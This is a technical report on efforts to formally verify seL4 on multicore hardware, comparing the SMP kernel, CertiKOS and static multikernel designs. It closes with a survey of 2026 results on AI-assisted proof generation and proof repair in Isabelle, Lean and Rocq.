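Concurrent:  state ⇒ set of (trace, outcome)
    trace   = list of (Self or Env, state)
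    outcome = Failed, Incomplete, or Result (value, final state)
```

The sequential type is called a state monad, and the concurrent type is called a trace monad. A monad here is a way of chaining operations so that each receives the result and state left by the previous one. The trace lists the steps that other cores can observe or cause. `Self` marks a step by the operation, and `Env` marks a step by its environment, meaning everything else on the machine. `Incomplete` marks a run that was cut short, so that the guarantee also applies to an operation that hasn't finished.

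Suppose an operation adds 1 to x, allows interference, and adds 1 again:

```
x = x + 1
interference
x = x + 1
```

If x starts at 5, the sequential model has one result, 7. The concurrent model has many, including these:

| What other cores do | Trace | Final x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (Self, 6) | 7 |
| Set x to 20 | (Self, 6), (Env, 20) | 21 |
| Set x to 20, then to 8 | (Self, 6), (Env, 20), (Env, 8) | 9 |

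The second addition isn't in the trace because other cores can't see it until the next interference point. Adding a rely condition that no other core changes x rules out the last two rows, so the result is always 7, as in the sequential model.

The model represents two operations running in parallel by pairing traces that go through the same states in the same order. A `Self` step for one operation must be an `Env` step for the other.

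#### Which proofs can survive

Changing the type invalidates every existing proof at first, because each is about operations of the old type. Klein aimed to make the new operations look so similar that most of the old proof scripts would work again.

The seL4 researchers allowed interference only where the specification contains an explicit `interference`, whereas most concurrent languages allow it between any two steps unless the programmer forbids it. Most of the kernel runs under the lock, so long stretches of the specification don't need it.

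In those stretches the familiar laws still hold. For example, two consecutive reads of the state give the same result, so an engineer can replace them with one. That law fails only if there is an interference point between the reads, and the specification must include one before the kernel reads memory that a user program can change.

Klein hoped to reuse the text of the specifications, the invariant proofs, and the refinement proofs wherever the kernel behaves sequentially. He ended his talk by saying that most of the sequential proofs could probably be reused. According to Andronick and colleagues, the old proofs can mostly be reused to show that each core's code is correct by itself. New work is needed to show that the cores don't interfere with one another, and for the entry and exit code, the deletion procedure, and the additional system calls.

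### COMPLX and atomic steps in C

At the bottom layer, the C parser translates the kernel into SIMPL, a language for sequential programs. Andronick and colleagues extended SIMPL to make COMPLX, adding a command that runs several programs in parallel and another, `Await b c`, that blocks until condition b is true and then runs c atomically.

The team used `Await` to model what a core can do. Each core has a variable that records its active task, either the kernel or one user thread, and every statement waits until its task is active. So only one task can run on a core at a time, while tasks on different cores can interleave freely.

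COMPLX supports two methods for verifying such programs. In the older one, Owicki-Gries, the engineer checks every statement of each program against the facts that the other programs depend on. The number of checks grows with the square of the amount of code, so 10,000 lines could need roughly 100 million checks. The team thought this unlikely to work for all of multicore seL4, so it used the second method, rely/guarantee, for its own model.

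A queue insertion takes several writes in C but may be one step in the design specification. Suppose core 0 has linked a new thread after the old last thread but hasn't yet set the link back. At that moment the C state represents neither the old queue nor the new one, so the usual refinement relation does not hold.

Atomicity refinement deals with this by grouping the small C steps into one larger step. The two programs may differ temporarily, as long as the states that other cores can observe still match. For the queue, this requires a proof that no other core reads the links until core 0 has finished, which should follow from the lock. In Lewis's plan, this produces an adjusted version of the C program, which the engineers then relate to the design specification.

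Andronick and colleagues tested the refinement framework on a worked example and thought they could apply it to all of seL4 with funding. Six years later, Lewis still called the framework a proof of concept and listed unfinished work on the C parser, the Haskell translator and the trace monad's proof rules. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* lists the SMP project as on hold for lack of funding. In *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, Mcleod called verified SMP configurations "still a long way away".

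Meanwhile, Zhao (2026), in *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad*, has used the trace monad for another purpose, reasoning about interference between user programs. The example is a pipeline of three programs that pass data through shared memory. Zhao's rules let a proof about one program leave out the private memory of the others, which ordinary rely/guarantee specifications have to include.

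### CertiKOS

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) verified a concurrent kernel, mC2, which they built using *CertiKOS*, their framework for building such kernels. mC2 has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and uses fine-grained locking, in which many locks each protect part of the data. They proved that mC2 follows its specification and that every system call eventually returns. In *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019) estimate that supporting concurrency took less than two person-years.

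The method has much in common with the seL4 researchers' plan. It represents shared data as a log of events and replays the log to compute the current state. For example, a lock might hand out numbered tickets. If the log shows that core 1 took ticket 0 and core 2 took ticket 1, and no core has released the lock, then core 1 holds it. To verify code on one core, the proof treats that code as sequential and inserts the other cores' events at the points where they could affect it.

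mC2 is also built in layers. Suppose a function takes a lock, calls f and g, and releases the lock. Once the researchers have verified it, the next layer up treats the whole function as one event. They can then ignore the lock when they verify code that calls the function.

seL4 wasn't designed for this. Lewis describes it as neither small nor modular, because it is a microkernel built for speed. Its invariants relate distant parts of memory, and many capabilities can refer to the same object, so there is no obvious way to stack its 500 functions in layers. CertiKOS also requires synchronisation, normally a lock, for every ordinary access to shared memory. seL4's entry code relies on a thread control block before it has the lock, so either the kernel or the method would have to change.

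Klein (2020), in the mailing-list thread *CAmkES, Virtual Machines and Multicore Guarantees*, argued that CertiKOS was easier to verify because its interface is much simpler and its cores mostly use separate data. As he understood it, the cores also didn't communicate through the kernel at all, which seems too strong because Gu and colleagues describe a queue for waking a thread on another core. Klein acknowledged that it was hard to tell from the papers which features the kernel had.

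The memory model is another obstacle. The CertiKOS proof assumes that atomic instructions take effect in one agreed order on all cores. Gu and colleagues believed that the result would also hold under x86's actual rules, which are fairly strict, but said this needed more formal work. Most of seL4's verified configurations are for Arm, where the reordering in the CLH lock could happen.

Even without these differences, the effort spent on mC2 would be a poor estimate of the effort needed for seL4. Gu and colleagues designed the kernel and its proof together, and they used a different proof assistant, Coq. The seL4 engineers have to add concurrency to more than a million lines of Isabelle proof that assume there is none.

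## Can running one kernel per core give a verified multicore system?

The SMP kernel is hard to verify mainly because its cores share data. A static multikernel instead runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy has its own memory, threads, page tables and scheduler queues, and never follows a pointer into another copy's data. Two cores can still run kernel code at the same time, but they can't lose a thread by updating the same queue, because they share no queues.

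Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and wake each other with inter-processor interrupts. Mcleod wanted a design with no concurrency inside any kernel and no changes to the verified C code. Most of the single-core proof should then apply to each copy of the kernel, and the main new task is to show that the copies stay separate.

### The clustered multikernel

*The Clustered Multikernel* (von Tessin, 2012) describes a way to turn a verified single-core kernel into a multicore one and carry the proof over. The design divides the machine into nodes. Cores in the same node share one kernel under a big lock, and different nodes share no kernel data. The design is a plain multikernel if each node has one core, and the big-lock design if one node has all the cores. Designers can also choose a configuration in between, such as one node for each group of cores on the same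 chip.

To reason about each node separately, von Tessin first proved that the nodes' memory for kernel objects does not overlap after booting, and that no kernel later creates an object outside its own memory. The second property was easy to prove because it was a special case of an invariant from the original seL4 proof. The boot property was much harder because some cores read memory while others are still writing. The first core writes a description of the memory layout and starts one core in each node, and those cores start others.

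A core can also hold its writes in a store buffer before they reach memory. If core 0 writes the layout and then signals core 1 to start, the signal could arrive before the writes reach memory, and core 1 would read the old contents. The boot code therefore needs a memory fence before each such signal. Nobody had seen an x86 processor reorder the writes and the signal, but the manuals did not rule it out. The proofs about isolation and memory accesses during booting came to 6,400 lines.

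#### Lifting the single-core proof

Nodes with several cores need a further argument. von Tessin divided the kernel state into a part h that all the node's cores share and a local part l for each core, which includes the pointer to its current thread. In outline:

```
step of core i:
    combine h and core i's l into a single-core state
    run an ordinary single-core step
    split the result into a new h and a new l for core i
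```

The cores take such steps in any order. The lifting theorem states that if one single-core program refines another, the multicore version of the first refines the multicore version of the second. The definitions and proof total only 150 lines.

The theorem requires every invariant to split into one statement about h and another about l. "Every scheduler queue contains only real threads" meets this requirement because it concerns only h, but "The current thread is in a valid state" doesn't, because the pointer to the thread is in l and the thread is in h. Core 1 can make core 0's invariant false by deleting the thread that core 0 is running.

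Trying to prove these invariants exposed the deletion problem described in the previous section. The repair took 80 lines of C, but it added two thread states and eight points at which the kernel can stop partway through an operation. Proving just one new invariant took 1,000 lines. With one core per node, the deletion problem does not arise, so the repair and its proof are not needed.

#### What was still missing

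Von Tessin estimated that the whole extension would take about 12,000 lines of proof, compared with 200,000 for the original kernel. The 12,000 lines include an estimate for important proofs that did not yet exist. The theorems in the later thesis, *The Clustered Multikernel* (von Tessin, 2013), extend only to the design specification, not to the C code, and assume most of the boot code's correctness.

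The prototype and its memory model suited x86, but the existing seL4 proof was for Arm, whose processors reorder memory operations more freely. For nodes with several cores, the lifting theorem also assumes that the lock makes each kernel call indivisible, but seL4's entry and exit code runs outside the lock.

For a plain multikernel, von Tessin proved that the design specification refines the abstract specification on each node considered separately. Extending this proof to a machine that runs all the nodes at once relies on the isolation result, and the final theorem does not model the other nodes.

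### Two kernels on two cores

Mcleod gave an example in which a client on core 0 asks a program called Adder on core 1 to add numbers. The configuration gives each kernel 256 MB of memory and sets aside another 256 MB for sharing:

| Physical addresses | Use |
|---|---|
| 0x40000000–0x4FFFFFFF | Kernel 0 and its programs |
| 0x50000000–0x5FFFFFFF | Kernel 1 and its programs |
| 0x60000000–0x6FFFFFFF | Shared by programs on both cores |

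To add 2 and 3, the client writes both numbers to the shared range and uses a capability to send core 1 an interrupt. Kernel 1 passes the interrupt on as a signal, which wakes Adder. Adder writes 5 to the shared range and sends an interrupt back. Each kernel handles an incoming interrupt from another core like a device interrupt, which the single-core proof already covers.

Several conditions must hold when the kernels start:

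- Their private ranges must not overlap. Suppose someone mistakenly starts kernel 1's range at 0x4F000000. Kernel 0 could then put a thread control block at 0x4F800000 while kernel 1 puts a page table at the same address. seL4's invariant that no two objects overlap would not catch this, because each kernel's specification contains only its own objects.
- Neither kernel may give its programs access to the other's range. Each kernel's configuration therefore lists the other's range as reserved. Otherwise kernel 0 might treat those addresses as belonging to a device and let a driver write to them.
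- Both kernels must treat the shared range as memory for programs only, and never put their own objects there.
- Each device must belong to one kernel, and no device may write directly to either kernel's data.

Once the system is running, each kernel must still create objects only in its own range, and no program may acquire a capability to the other kernel's range. The kernels must never rely on the contents of the shared range, because a program on the other core could change them during a kernel call. Message buffers that a kernel reads must therefore be in private memory.

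In a mailing-list exchange in 2020, Mcleod warned that separate kernels would have to trust each other not to overwrite kernel data, which was outside the proof's assumptions. Demi asked in reply whether it would be enough for the first program on each core to give up any dangerous capabilities. Since seL4 programs can't create rights to memory from nothing, no later program could regain those capabilities.

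That argument about programs relies on both kernels being correct. Each kernel follows its specification only if the other leaves its memory alone, but this mutual dependence need not make the argument circular. Suppose the separation holds at boot and one kernel later makes the first write into the other's memory. Until that write, nothing had damaged either kernel, so both were following their specifications. The specifications don't allow such a write, so it can't happen. Checking this argument in Isabelle requires a model that contains both kernels.

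In a forum discussion, *Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?*, a developer compared the second kernel to a device with direct access to memory. The single-core theorem already assumes that such devices do not interfere with the kernel, so in the developer's view most of the current verification still applies if the partitioning is right. This argument seems reasonable for memory, but hardware that both kernels control is harder to partition. The developer added that sharing interrupt controllers "currently works mostly by chance."

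### Proofcraft's roadmap

Lewis presented Proofcraft's plan for the static multikernel at the 2024 seL4 summit. The plan's main attraction is that users get some assurance before the proof is finished. A proof of the SMP kernel must handle full concurrency from the start and provides no assurance until it is complete.

| Step | Work | Assurance it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the code changes | Add a way to send interrupts between cores and update the sequential proofs | Each kernel is correct if nothing interferes with it |
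| 2. List the obligations | State what separation requires, such as disjoint resources | Users know what they are still taking on trust |
| 3. Prove the obligations | Prove each one separately with the existing sequential methods | Assumptions about separation become theorems |
| 4. Parametrise the specifications | Replace fixed values, such as the kernel's place in memory, with parameters | The specifications can describe several kernels |
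| 5. Add coarse concurrency | Let several kernels take turns in one model, with each kernel call as a single step | The model confirms some obligations and may reveal missing ones |
| 6. Complete the concurrency framework | Finish the proof rules and translation tools described in the previous section | None by itself |
| 7. Prove functional correctness | Allow kernel calls on different cores to overlap | The multikernel's C code follows its specification |

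The platform work described earlier should help with step 4, since it already replaces fixed memory addresses with parameters.

Step 5 models each kernel call as a single step, while step 7 lets the individual writes of different calls interleave. Suppose kernels 0 and 1 each make one call containing two writes. Step 5 allows two orders, since either call can come first, and step 7 allows six orders of the four writes. If each kernel writes only to its own memory range, all six leave memory in the same final state, so the engineers can treat one call as finishing before the other begins. The same reasoning covers longer calls.

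The proof for one kernel per core should be much easier than one for the SMP kernel, where the order of two writes to a shared queue matters. This reasoning doesn't cover anything the kernels share, so the interrupt controller and the shared memory need their own arguments.

In 2024 Lewis marked only step 1 as complete, although the proof work on the interrupt capability described earlier was still under way in July 2025. According to *Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?*, the kernel now has system calls for sending these interrupts on Arm, and RISC-V programs can send them through the machine's firmware. As far as the developer knew, nobody was working on the x86 version, because people using multikernels on x86 did not need it.

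#### Dyvercon

Germany's Cyberagentur, a public agency that funds cybersecurity research, is paying for the next part of the work. Cyberagentur's *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten* gives the project's full title as "Dynamism, performance, and proof for complex cyber-physical systems". Proofcraft and Kry10, a New Zealand company that builds an operating system on seL4, are contracted to carry it out from August 2024 to August 2028. Besides the proof work, the project is meant to produce a development kit, a supported hardware configuration and a demonstration system.

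In April 2026 Klein reported on the project's progress at a Cyberagentur meeting. Proofcraft describes the work as extending the seL4 proofs to a static multikernel, but lists no further completed steps. By December 2026 there seems to have been no announcement of a functional correctness proof for the multikernel, or of a date for one.

Proofcraft and Mcleod both see the multikernel as a step toward a verified SMP kernel. Mcleod would first build a concurrent proof framework for the multikernel, then give the kernels a common domain schedule, then a common address space, and then add faster signals between cores and more shared resources. The developer on the forum expected that the SMP kernel would never be verified. There is little evidence for either view yet, because nobody has finished even the version without shared kernel data.

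### Is one big lock fast enough?

Before 2026, the main published performance argument for the SMP kernel was that one big lock is enough because seL4's system calls are short (Peters and colleagues, 2015).

In a poster for the 2026 summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW used the same fact to argue against the lock. A core has to acquire and release the lock on every kernel call, even when no other core needs it. If this takes 150 cycles, it adds 5% to a call that takes 3,000 cycles but 50% to one that takes 300.

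Zhu found that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical seL4 operations, according to the abstracts published by seL4. A multikernel scaled better than the SMP kernel and kept system calls as fast as on a single core. The abstract doesn't give the processor, the number of cores or the operations, so it is unclear how much of the 50% came from the lock itself and how much from waiting for other cores.

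The effect on a whole system is usually much smaller. A program that spends 4% of its time in the affected operations would take about 2% longer. Zhu's result still matters for a system made of many small components, because its components call the kernel constantly. It also weakens the case for von Tessin's clusters, because every cluster with more than one core needs a lock.

The two results are compatible. Peters and colleagues focused mainly on how well the kernel scales as cores are added, while Zhu also considered the overhead of each call compared with a kernel without a lock. That overhead was easier to accept when the only alternative was more complicated locking.

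Von Tessin describes an older measurement of a multikernel under a realistic load, from the RapiLog project. RapiLog ran a database with 32 clients in a Linux virtual machine, on a multikernel version of seL4 with four cores. Virtualisation slowed the database by up to 9%, but the processor spent only 1.05% of its time outside the virtual machine. RapiLog's researchers attributed the rest of the slowdown to the processor's virtualisation hardware. This shows that one guest system can use several cores under separate kernels, although the comparison did not include an SMP version of seL4.

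### What fixed partitions make difficult

A designer has to decide before the system boots how much memory each kernel will ever need for its own objects. If kernel 0 runs out of memory for thread control blocks, it can't use kernel 1's spare memory. Ordinary program memory is more flexible, because managers on different cores can coordinate to pass parts of the shared range between them.

Threads have a similar restriction. The SMP kernel can move a thread to another core by changing its scheduler queue. In a multikernel, the thread control block and page tables belong to one kernel, so a program has to create a new thread on the other core and copy the old one's state. The new thread also needs its own page tables, which must map every address to the same shared memory as before. If the old address space later changes, software on both cores has to keep the copies consistent.

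Calls between cores also move out of the kernel. The developer in *Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?* outlines how client A on core 0 could call server B on core 1:

1. A calls a proxy, a small helper program on core 0.
2. The proxy writes the request to shared memory and sends core 1 an interrupt.
3. A second proxy on core 1 reads the request and calls B.
4. The reply returns by the same route.

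One proxy could handle all the servers, but anyone who took control of it could interfere with all their calls. The developer recommends at least a separate proxy for each server on each core, and prefers message queues to calls in new designs. The kernel proof does not cover any of this software.

Frameworks could hide much of this from application developers. Heiser (*TS R&D Update*, September 2025) listed multikernel support as work in progress and said that Microkit, a framework for building fairly static seL4 systems, would mostly take care of the details.

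#### Servers with hundreds of cores

The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a hypervisor based on seL4, to isolate customers' virtual machines in cloud data centres. The abstract of its talk at the 2025 seL4 Summit describes servers with hundreds of cores and terabytes of memory, and calls the static multikernel "the agreed path to multicore seL4."

Such servers share much more hardware than Mcleod's example. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) focuses on the IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach. The IOMMU looks up a device in a table of descriptors and then follows that device's own page tables. Different kernels can own different page tables, but they must share the table of descriptors. A mistake in a shared entry could let a device on one core write to another kernel's memory.

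Network cards are easier to divide, because a hardware feature called SR-IOV can make one card appear as many virtual devices, each with its own IOMMU entry. Neutrality expects this to work well on a multikernel. But virtual devices can come and go while the server is running, and their capabilities would have to move between kernels. Neutrality thinks duplicating those capabilities on every kernel would use too many resources, and expects to need a way to transfer them.

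Such duplication can use a lot of space when kernels share memory. Suppose 100 kernels need access to the same 1 GB, divided into 4 KB pages. Each kernel needs 262,144 capabilities, one per page. At 32 bytes per capability slot, the total across all 100 kernels is about 800 MB, nearly as much as the memory they share. With 2 MB pages, the total falls to 1.6 MB, but programs can then share memory only in blocks of that size.

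The verified x86-64 configuration also excludes virtualisation hardware and the IOMMU. Neutrality's market is almost entirely x86, so a multikernel proof for Arm would still need a great deal of work before it covered Atoll.

#### Who divides the machine?

The boot code must set up the separation, and the single-core proof assumes that this code is correct. A multikernel makes the assumption more demanding because several kernels must start with consistent memory maps. The developer in *Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?* reports that people currently build the kernel several times with different hardware descriptions, or modify the boot code by hand to assign each kernel its memory.

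Building one kernel per memory layout is impractical on many servers because their firmware reports the layout only at startup. The firmware's map also covers the whole machine, so it doesn't show which part belongs to which core. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality therefore proposed, in the 2026 seL4 abstracts, that a separate program divide the machine before seL4 starts and give each kernel a map of its own resources, including memory that the kernel should only pass on to programs.

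This would make it easier to state exactly what a kernel assumes at boot, but it would not prove that the maps are right. If the separate program gave two kernels the same page, each could start in a state that looked valid by itself, so someone would have to check all the maps together. That check is fairly simple, since it mostly compares address ranges, and it might be better to verify than the present boot code.

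### One kernel core for all the others

Riverside Research, an American research organisation, has a prototype that avoids dividing the kernel's memory. Brookes (2026) presented it at the September summit as Single Kernel Multicore seL4 (SKMS). Only one core runs the seL4 kernel. Programs on the other cores run in address spaces that contain no part of the kernel, and their system calls go to the kernel core as requests. The kernel's scheduler chooses which program runs on each of the other cores.

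This would remove two of the multikernel's main restrictions. A single kernel would manage all threads, so it could move them between cores and use any free memory for its objects. The kernel core would also handle one request at a time, which is close to the sequence of kernel calls in the existing proof.

However, programs on the other cores keep running while the kernel works. They could change a message after the kernel has checked it, and the kernel could delete a thread or page table that another core is still using. The single-core proof doesn't cover these interactions or the privileged code that each of the other cores needs to forward requests and switch programs.

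Performance could also be a problem. If every system call occupied the kernel core for one microsecond, the other cores together could make at most a million calls per second, however many there were. Each call would also have to travel to another core and back, even when the client and server shared a core. The abstract gives no measurements. The prototype runs on x86 and implements only the basic parts of the design. Brookes offered the proof idea as a preliminary one for the seL4 community to discuss.

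## How much proof maintenance can AI do?

A kernel change can create several kinds of proof work. A lemma's statement may be settled, with only its proof missing. An old proof may no longer fit the code, as happened with the single-exit edit to `invokeTCB_ReadRegisters`. Or the change may need a new specification or invariant, as reply capabilities did, so someone has to work out what to prove. Researchers published results on all of these in 2026, but the two large tests on seL4 itself covered only missing proofs for settled statements.

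### Re-proving seL4's lemmas

Researchers test AI proof generation by hiding the proof of a known lemma and having a program look for one. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used FVEL, a dataset of 29,125 seL4 theorems. The paper's best system proved 77.6% of the theorems it was tested on.

The system looks for a proof one step at a time. A small language model reads the current goal and proposes 128 next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Every step that works leads to a new goal, so the search grows into a tree. If a step fails because the model named a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes existing lemmas with similar names. If the method doesn't apply, the system tries the same lemmas with a dozen common methods.

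Three tools then prune the goals. Isabelle's Nitpick and QuickCheck look for counterexamples, since a goal that has one can't be proved. The third tool finds goals equivalent to earlier ones. In a proof about overflow in machine words, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to duplicate goals, and 52% of the remaining goals had counterexamples.

The search continues from the goals with the best scores. A goal's score is roughly the average log probability that the model gave to the steps leading to it. Suppose one goal took two steps with probability 0.5 each, and another took a single step with probability 0.3. The two-step path has the lower total probability, 0.25, but the better average, so the system explores it first. Without the averaging, the system would rarely explore long proofs. If the search runs out of attempts, the system passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer,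 an Isabelle tool that sends goals to external automatic provers.

The model was trained on 26,081 of the theorems. FVEL's validation and test sets are random samples of the remaining theorems. Its "test-hard" set comes from three parts of the seL4 proofs that are entirely absent from the training data, including the proofs about system initialisation.

| Method | Validation | Test | Test-hard | All |
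|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene (GPT-4o with some example proofs) | 6.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| FVEL's own model, which writes whole proofs | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.5% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.3% |
| Tree search, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 73.6% | 74.9% | 61.1% | 70.4% |
| Tree search, 7-billion-parameter model | 79.8% | 89.0% | 69.8% | 77.6% |

The last row doesn't quite match the counts elsewhere in the paper, where He and colleagues list 2,167 proved theorems and 692 unproved ones, or 75.8% proved. On the test set, the counts give about 80%, not 89%.

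A bigger caveat is that the percentages give a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof. The theorems that the system solved account for only 36% of the lines of human proof in the evaluation. It solved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save human experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort. They didn't measure experts at work, but gave the system the first 10%, 20% and so on of each human proof and checked whether it could finish. Theorems that the system proved with no help, again counted equally whatever their length, account for 77.6 of the 79.8 points. The partial proofs helped surprisingly little, since starting from 90% of the human proof raised the success rate only to 86%.

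Most failed searches went many steps before running out of attempts, and only 3.7% stopped within ten steps of the start. On the failed validation theorems, Isabelle rejected about 70% of the proposed steps, and about 60% of the errors came from citing a lemma that didn't exist in that context. Sledgehammer could not finish any of these proofs.

The other large test shows how much finding the right lemmas matters. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, a method for training a seven-billion-parameter model to write a whole proof at once, explaining each step. The researchers chose one important theory from each of l4v's ten groups of proofs and allowed up to 256 attempts per theorem. The model proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 52%. It did better on the abstract invariants (57 of 105) than on CRefine (13 of 46).

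AutoReal's model also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. In a separate experiment on the 105 invariant theorems, the trained model proved only 24 without this help. A maintainer would have to find the lemmas first, so 52% is too optimistic a forecast for everyday use. The successful proofs were also short, averaging about two steps each.

### What a finished proof leaves out

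Re-proving lemmas resembles one part of maintenance. When engineers add an invariant, `crunch` proves only the routine preservation lemmas, and they have to prove the rest themselves, which may number in the hundreds. The statements of these lemmas are easy to generate and many of the proofs are short, so a system that proves even half of them overnight would be useful.

Most other maintenance is less like the benchmark. Every theorem in a finished proof is true, and someone has already proved the smaller lemmas it needs. After a kernel change, a theorem might be false. If a proof search fails, the engineer can't tell whether the theorem is false or the search was too weak, unless Nitpick or QuickCheck finds a counterexample. Someone also has to invent any missing lemmas, and dividing a long proof into manageable lemmas is much of the work.

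The benchmark is harder than maintenance in one respect, because it hides the old proof, which an engineer repairing a lemma can read.

The seL4 proofs are also public, so the models may have been trained on them before the tests. He and colleagues found that the generated proofs differed a good deal from the human ones, especially for longer theorems, which is decent evidence against simple copying. It doesn't show how well the system would perform on a new feature whose lemmas aren't in its training data, although the 70% on the test-hard set is encouraging.

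A correct proof can still be a poor one to maintain. The lemma `hv_inv_ex` states that handling a memory fault preserves any property that held beforehand. The human proof is a single step:

```
by (cases vp;
    wpsimp wp: dmo_inv getDFSR_inv getFAR_inv
               getIFSR_inv getRestartPC_inv)
```

The human proof relies on existing lemmas, such as `getDFSR_inv`, which establish that reading a hardware register changes nothing. The system's 29-step proof uses none of them and instead unfolds definitions like `getDFSR_def`. It also breaks l4v's rules by relying on variable names that Isabelle apparently generated, `aa` and `ba`. If someone later changes how the kernel reads that register, the human proof needs only `getDFSR_inv` to remain true, whereas the generated proof may fail at several steps.

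Both tests used small models that can run on local hardware, so the results don't show the limit of what AI can prove. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents running on a much stronger model produced a complete proof of that theorem in Lean, another proof assistant, in just under two weeks. The agents had a published proof to follow, which kernel engineers usually don't have. But a system that can do this would probably score well above 77.6% on seL4's lemmas, particularly if it could search the repository and run Isabelle itself. He et al. leave such agents to future work.

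### Repairing a proof after a change

In *Agentic Proof Automation*, Xu and Odersky (2026) recorded 189 tasks that they gave to general-purpose coding agents. The agents worked on a Lean proof, over 14,000 lines long, about a programming language's type system. Besides ordinary file searching and editing, their main tool was a program that runs Lean and prints each error with the surrounding code.

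| Task | Number | Succeeded | Needed human help | Average Lean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | 51 | 41 (80%) | 20% | 8.3 |
| Repair a broken proof | 48 | 43 (90%) | 8% | 4.9 |
| Change definitions and proofs on request | 35 | 28 (80%) | 23% | 6.6 |
| State a property formally and prove it | 23 | 20 (87%) | 35% | 8.3 |
| Answer a question | 21 | 21 (100%) | 0% | 0.3 |
| Routine chores | 11 | 11 (100%) | 9% | 2.1 |
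| All | 189 | 164 (87%) | 16% | 5.9 |

The successes include tasks that needed human help. Repair did best among the tasks that involved proofs, which Xu and Odersky attribute to the broken proof showing the agent the intended argument. Of the five unsuccessful repairs, two were partial and one failed outright. In the other two, the agent presumably reported a problem with the specification, which the study counts as a separate outcome.

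One repair shows why that outcome is valuable. Xu and Odersky had added memory cells that programs could read and write, which broke proofs in many places. The agent fixed ten problems in one file in 14 minutes, but it could not repair a theorem about hiding unused resources. According to the theorem, if a program step uses only the resources in a set C, the step still works after everything outside C is hidden. Suppose C contains a file but not the cell x. The new rule for reading still allowed the program to read x. Hiding x made that step impossible, so the theorem was false.

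The agent worked this out, marked the unfinished cases with "sorry", and explained that the rule should require the cell to be in C. The researchers agreed and told it to change the rule. A seL4 engineer has to make the same kind of judgement when an Isabelle step fails.

Agents may not succeed as often on seL4. The proof in this study is perhaps a hundredth the size of l4v, and the people who assigned the tasks had designed the proof and also judged the outcomes. Even in this smaller proof, the agents sometimes failed to find relevant lemmas. Still, the models in the study were already old by the end of 2026, and nothing about the repair work seems specific to type systems.

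### Agents and the xv6 kernel

The best evidence about kernels comes from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that was not designed with verification in mind. It runs on several cores, uses many separate locks, takes interrupts while kernel code is running, and contains a file system.

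The proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), covers the bytes of the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of RISC-V hardware. One theorem is that the kernel always maintains its invariants, whatever user programs do. Another restricts console output. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors in response.

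The proof handles concurrency with separation logic, in which code may access a piece of memory only if its proof owns that piece. Taking a lock grants ownership of whatever the lock protects, and releasing the lock gives it back. In xv6, a lock called `wait_lock` protects each process's record of its parent. The function `freeproc` wrote to that record while holding a different lock. Its proof therefore lacked ownership of the record, and attempting the proof exposed the bug. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

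The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. Agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and other tools generated 331,000 more. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts. Half were 13 words or shorter, and in these the researchers typically asked for the proof of one function. In the longer ones, they told the agents which abstractions to use. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented servers.

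#### The 26 updates

Almost any edit to a program can break a proof about its binary. Suppose a new check adds four bytes of machine code. Every function stored after it moves by four bytes, and earlier code that calls those functions needs new offsets. A proof that uses an old address then fails, even if the function it describes hasn't changed.

During the project, the agents updated the proof to a new version of the source code 26 times. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure 25 of these updates, from the prompt that requested each one to the finished commit. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

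The shortest update took two minutes. Most of the work in these updates was mechanical, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had asked the agents to write scripts for it. The scripts regenerate the description of each function's machine code and replace old offsets throughout the proofs. They presumably did nearly everything in the two-minute update, though Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't say what it changed.

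The longest update took 12.2 hours, almost a third of the total. The C code had gained a check, so both the specification and the proof had to change, and most of the kernel's addresses had also moved. The three updates to the hardware model varied similarly. Two took 0.8 and 1.7 hours, while one that required new page-table arguments took 10.9. Agents have made the mechanical work quick, but a change of meaning still takes far longer to handle, as it does in seL4.

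#### Comparing the costs with seL4

Thirty-five minutes is far less than the person-weeks and person-years that engineers have spent re-verifying seL4, but the figures mostly measure different work. Changes in addresses don't break seL4's handwritten proof, because that proof is about C code. The single-exit edit did break CRefine, though it would have left a proof about the binary intact.

The changes differ too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly fixed bugs and removed debugging features. They also added a simple sandbox for untrusted programs, but nothing like MCS. Agent time includes waiting for Rocq but not the researchers' thinking, so nobody can convert it into person-hours.

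| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 10,000–12,000 lines, microkernel | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, Unix-like |
| Cores in the proof | One | Eight |
| Main result | C code follows a specification of every kernel operation | Kernel keeps its invariants; listed shell commands print only permitted output |
| Level of the handwritten or agent-written proof | C | Machine code |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved, given the hardware model |
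| Confidentiality | Proved for some configurations | Not proved |
| Every kernel call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| Effort for the first proof | 11 person-years, without reusable tools | 102 days, two researchers and their agents |

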